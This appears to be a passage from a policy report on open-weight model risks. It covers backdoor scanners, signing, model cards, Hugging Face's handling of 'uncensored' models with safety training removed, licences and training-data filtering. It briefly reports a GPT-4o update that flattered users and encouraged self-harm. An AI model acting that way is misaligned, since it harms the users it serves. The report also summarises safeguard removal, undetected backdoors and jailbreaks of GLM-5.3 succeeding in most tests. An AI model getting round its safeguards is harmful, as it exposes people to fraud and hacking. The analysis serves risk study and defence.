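Detectors can still find backdoors that attackers have not designed to be undetectable. Microsoft's scanner, described earlier, caught most of the fixed-response backdoors in its tests and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 13 clean models (0.8¹³), and it would raise about 600,000 false alarms if used on three million clean models.

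The scanners that hubs use every day mostly look for problems other than backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues examined in detail how 289 flagged models load. The warnings concerned code that runs when a file loads or while the model is in use, and none was for a backdoor. The scanner's backdoor category covers changes to a model's structure, not poisoned weights. A model with a valid signature and a clean scan could therefore still have a backdoor in its weights, which neither check was designed to find.

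## Whether signing and documentation reduce misuse

Signing and documentation do little to stop misuse directly, because the person causing the harm would have to act on them. They could help indirectly if a hub, a company or a court used the information. No published study appears to have compared misuse with and without these measures. Most of the evidence concerns "uncensored" models, which someone has modified to remove the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

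### The argument from willing verifiers

A signature check protects users who run it and reject any file that fails. A hospital has good reason to do both, but a fraudster who wants a model to write messages in a bank's name does not. A valid signature on a laboratory's original model would not deter the fraudster, and a failed check on an uncensored version would not either, because they chose that version for its alterations.

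Signing could even help a fraudster who downloads an "uncensored" model a little. Some of these models contain malware aimed at the people who download them, so a signature from a familiar repackager would make the download safer.

The argument assumes that users control whether signatures are checked. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) expect hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure equipment, to be useful in niche applications at best, because users would need specialised hardware. The owner of an ordinary computer can choose software that doesn't check signatures.

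### Hubs that require a name or a model card

A hub could accept models only from publishers whose identity it has confirmed. This might deter some people from uploading models built for crime, and a banned publisher could not easily return under another name. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of such a rule on a model hub.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives some idea of whom an identity check would affect. The survey found 3,471 original uncensored models that at least 1,055 accounts had published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these publishers, 61% had released only one. An identity check might discourage some of them, but others work openly. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model made by the French company Mistral, and other accounts repackaged it 73 times. Venice.ai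 would presumably pass an identity check, and it could sign the files and publish an accurate record of how they were made, so an uncensored model can be a trusted build.

Requiring documentation could help a hub find uncensored models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and a smaller set of labelled datasets. Their program traced the base models and training data that publishers had listed for 17,104 models, and identified 11,598 as uncensored. One model's card did not mention safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain harmful material.

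The researchers then put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models from the uncensored group and 22 from the censored group. The uncensored models answered about 69% of the requests without refusing, compared with 23% for the censored models. However, the 11,598 models include some that were not made for harmful purposes, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a widely used base model that never had such safeguards.

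This method works because many publishers describe their models honestly. If hubs started deleting models because of what their model cards disclosed, publishers would have a reason to omit the base model's name or give a false one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misleading descriptions limit their method.

### What Hugging Face removed and what it left

Hugging Face's policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and attempts to generate malicious code, according to clauses reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy doesn't ban uncensored models as such. A model that answers every question can write malicious code, but its publisher may not have designed it for that purpose.

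Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored in July 2026 and also examined how Hugging Face applied this policy. In early October, the company took down an uncensored version of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 with "for offensive cyber" in its name. On 11 November, the same publisher still offered another uncensored GLM-5.3 under the same name without those words, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. If the two versions had the same weights, the takedown changed only how the model was advertised.

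Other accounts still offered models they advertised for offensive hacking. The creators of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

The hub relies largely on users to report problems. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. People who sought out an uncensored model have little reason to report it. Lin and colleagues found a "Not For All Audiences" label on 1,916 of their 11,598 models (16.5%) and treated it as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged them. But Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the label as a tag that can go in a model card's metadata. Publishers write that metadata, so many may have added the label themselves, and the figure could overstate how much moderation took place.

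People disagree about whether the hub should remove more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing safeguards, replied that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine".

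Defenders sometimes need models that refuse less. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model to analyse the July intrusion after leading commercial models had failed. The work involved submitting large amounts of real attack data, which can look like a request for help with an attack.

### Finding and removing copies

A hub that removes a model can also look for copies of it. Digests find only exact copies, but tests of a model's origin can link altered copies to the same parent. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compares these tests to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though people can get around it with some effort. The institute thinks the main obstacle to using the tests is building them into hubs.

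A hub can't use an origin test alone to decide which copies to delete, because a hospital's fine-tuned version of Qwen and an uncensored version would both match Qwen. The hub would also have to test how each model behaves, and Casper and colleagues describe testing thousands of models of different designs as an unsolved problem.

Copies also spread quickly, and deleting the original repository does not remove them. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed versions of uncensored models, or about 2.4 for each original. One publisher's 192 originals accounted for roughly 1,800 of the compressed versions. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hubs.

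Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed versions, so a hub might achieve more by acting against repackagers than against the original publishers. But one of the three had published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were uncensored versions, so banning it would also remove many ordinary models. Another account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of those models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many of them users can still find.

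People may also save models before a ban takes effect. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would ban models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models and re-upload them to Hugging Face.

Removing a model from the main catalogues may still reduce casual misuse. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Of their introductory pages, 43% mentioned Ollama, which makes models easy to install, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, as Ollama's catalogue matured and several months before the sharp increase in uncensored models. This suggests that convenience matters more to developers than the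 number of models available, though 10a Labs did not test whether removing models reduces misuse.

Nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but could not change or delete the files on other people's computers.

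### Companies that act on a warning

Documentation is more likely to prevent misuse when the person who wants to misuse a model uses it through a company's service. Suppose a bank is choosing a model for a public chatbot and reads in one model card that role-play often gets the model to help with fraud. The bank could choose another model or add a filter that blocks harmful answers. Its customers couldn't remove the filter, because the model would run on the bank's servers.

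Some warnings are specific enough to support such a decision. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, so a company might want to repeat the tests before relying on the comparison.

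There is no good evidence on how often companies change their plans because of such warnings, or how much misuse this prevents. The experiment that added detailed model cards on Hugging Face measured downloads. Chae and colleagues list the effect of documentation, use policies and licences on misuse as an open question. They suggest comparing misuse rates for models with more and less complete documentation, but warn that cause and effect would be hard to establish.

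Even if the bank chooses a safer model, a fraudster can download the one it rejected and run it at home. Some application developers also want a model without safeguards. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. It used a single AI classifier and didn't check its results against human judgements, so the 25% is a rough estimate. A model card warning that the model will help with hacking would probably attract the developer of a hacking tool.

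### Use policies and licences

The developer of a closed model can monitor its own servers for violations of its acceptable use policy and close the accounts responsible. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, the developer usually can't see how they use the model and may never learn of a violation.

A developer who does find a violation of its use policy may struggle to enforce the policy. Chae and colleagues explain that an open-source licence grants permission without requiring the user to agree to anything. A use policy adds restrictions, so it generally needs the user's agreement or something legally equivalent. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Only 21.2% of the most popular models had a policy that the researchers counted. Someone who downloads a hobbyist's GGUF version may also never visit the original developer's page.

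Courts also haven't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Copyright generally requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights. Open-source licences are copyright licences, so if courts decide that copyright doesn't protect weights, a developer may have no copyright claim against someone who breaks the licence.

Permissive licences can also contradict a use policy. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, modify and share the work, and its conditions for passing on copies don't limit what people use it for. Using the work for fraud is still a crime. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and separately forbids its use in weapons research, a weapons researcher can reply that the licence already allows it.

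The table shows how these problems apply to the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined.

| Where the policy is | Example | Share of the 500 models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a custom licence | Meta's Llama | 17.8% | The developer has to discover the violation and go to court |
| In a separate document that the model card mentions | Google's Gemma | 3.4% | The user may not have agreed to it |
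| In a separate document that neither the card nor the licence mentions | Alibaba's Qwen | 19.2% | The user may not know of it, and the licence usually permits any use |

Putting the policy inside the licence avoids the contradiction, and this practice seems to be spreading. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with use policies were gaining share of Hugging Face downloads from licences without restrictions.

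People often ignore licence terms, however. Lin and colleagues identified 98 open uncensored models behind 52 web applications. The licences of 25 of the models restricted commercial use, and 25 of the applications violated those terms by using such models commercially. One application had renamed its models, apparently to hide where they came from. These violations concerned business use, not harm to others, but they show that even services with public websites and paying customers may disregard a licence, and a criminal working in private has less to fear from breaking one.

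Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 adapted to AI models, with a use policy attached. They also propose that users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and that hubs remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These measures could influence companies that want to stay within the law and give hubs clearer grounds for removing a model. However, someone who got a copy elsewhere would not be asked to acknowledge the safety information.

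### Whether documentation helps people choose a model for harm

Detailed documentation of what a model can do might also help people who intend harm. Lin and colleagues compared the services that web applications offered with the abilities listed for the models behind them. They classified 55 services as malicious, and in 47 of these (85.45%) the developer had chosen a model whose description closely matched the service. For example, sites for sexual role-play tended to use models whose publishers described them as suitable for it.

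The match doesn't show that the descriptions influenced the choice. The developers may have tried several models or followed other people's recommendations. Sexual role-play was also one of the most common abilities listed for uncensored models, so some matches would occur by chance. Of the 55 services, 45 offered sexual role-play or stories, which the researchers counted as malicious, and only ten involved hacking or malicious code, too few to show much about how cybercriminals choose models.

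People who intend harm can also find out what a model does by testing it. Lin and colleagues estimated that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so installing a shortlist of 50 would take more than eight hours. They also found 32 listings about uncensored models on underground forums, some with instructions and recommendations. Someone with that advice would gain little from an official model card.

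Published safety assessments of more capable models raise the same concern. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could exploit known weaknesses in web browsers in 12% of attempts. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, had published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 17 September. Potential attackers could learn from both assessments that GLM-5.3 was worth trying. Defenders could also learn that attackers might soon have such a tool, and Fasano and colleagues note that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

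Neither side has direct evidence on whether detailed model cards help people choose models for harmful tasks, such as an experiment comparing choices made with and without the cards. Documentation probably saves unskilled people some searching, but it doesn't give the model any new ability. Publishers can limit this help by reporting a model's capabilities without including the exact prompts and tools that produced the most dangerous results.

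### Changing the model itself

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. A model that has never seen detailed instructions for making a biological weapon is less able to provide them, even after someone removes its safety training. The UK AI Security Institute reports from its research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford that filtering can be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. The research found no significant loss of performance. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

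Filtering works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but has not reliably prevented simpler behaviour, such as producing toxic text. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. It may also be a poor way to prevent hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

A user can also supply the missing information. In the research with EleutherAI and Oxford, a model that had not learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers. Determined users can also train the knowledge back in. Even when a model resists thousands of training steps, Casper and colleagues estimate that this retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although finding suitable training data could be harder.
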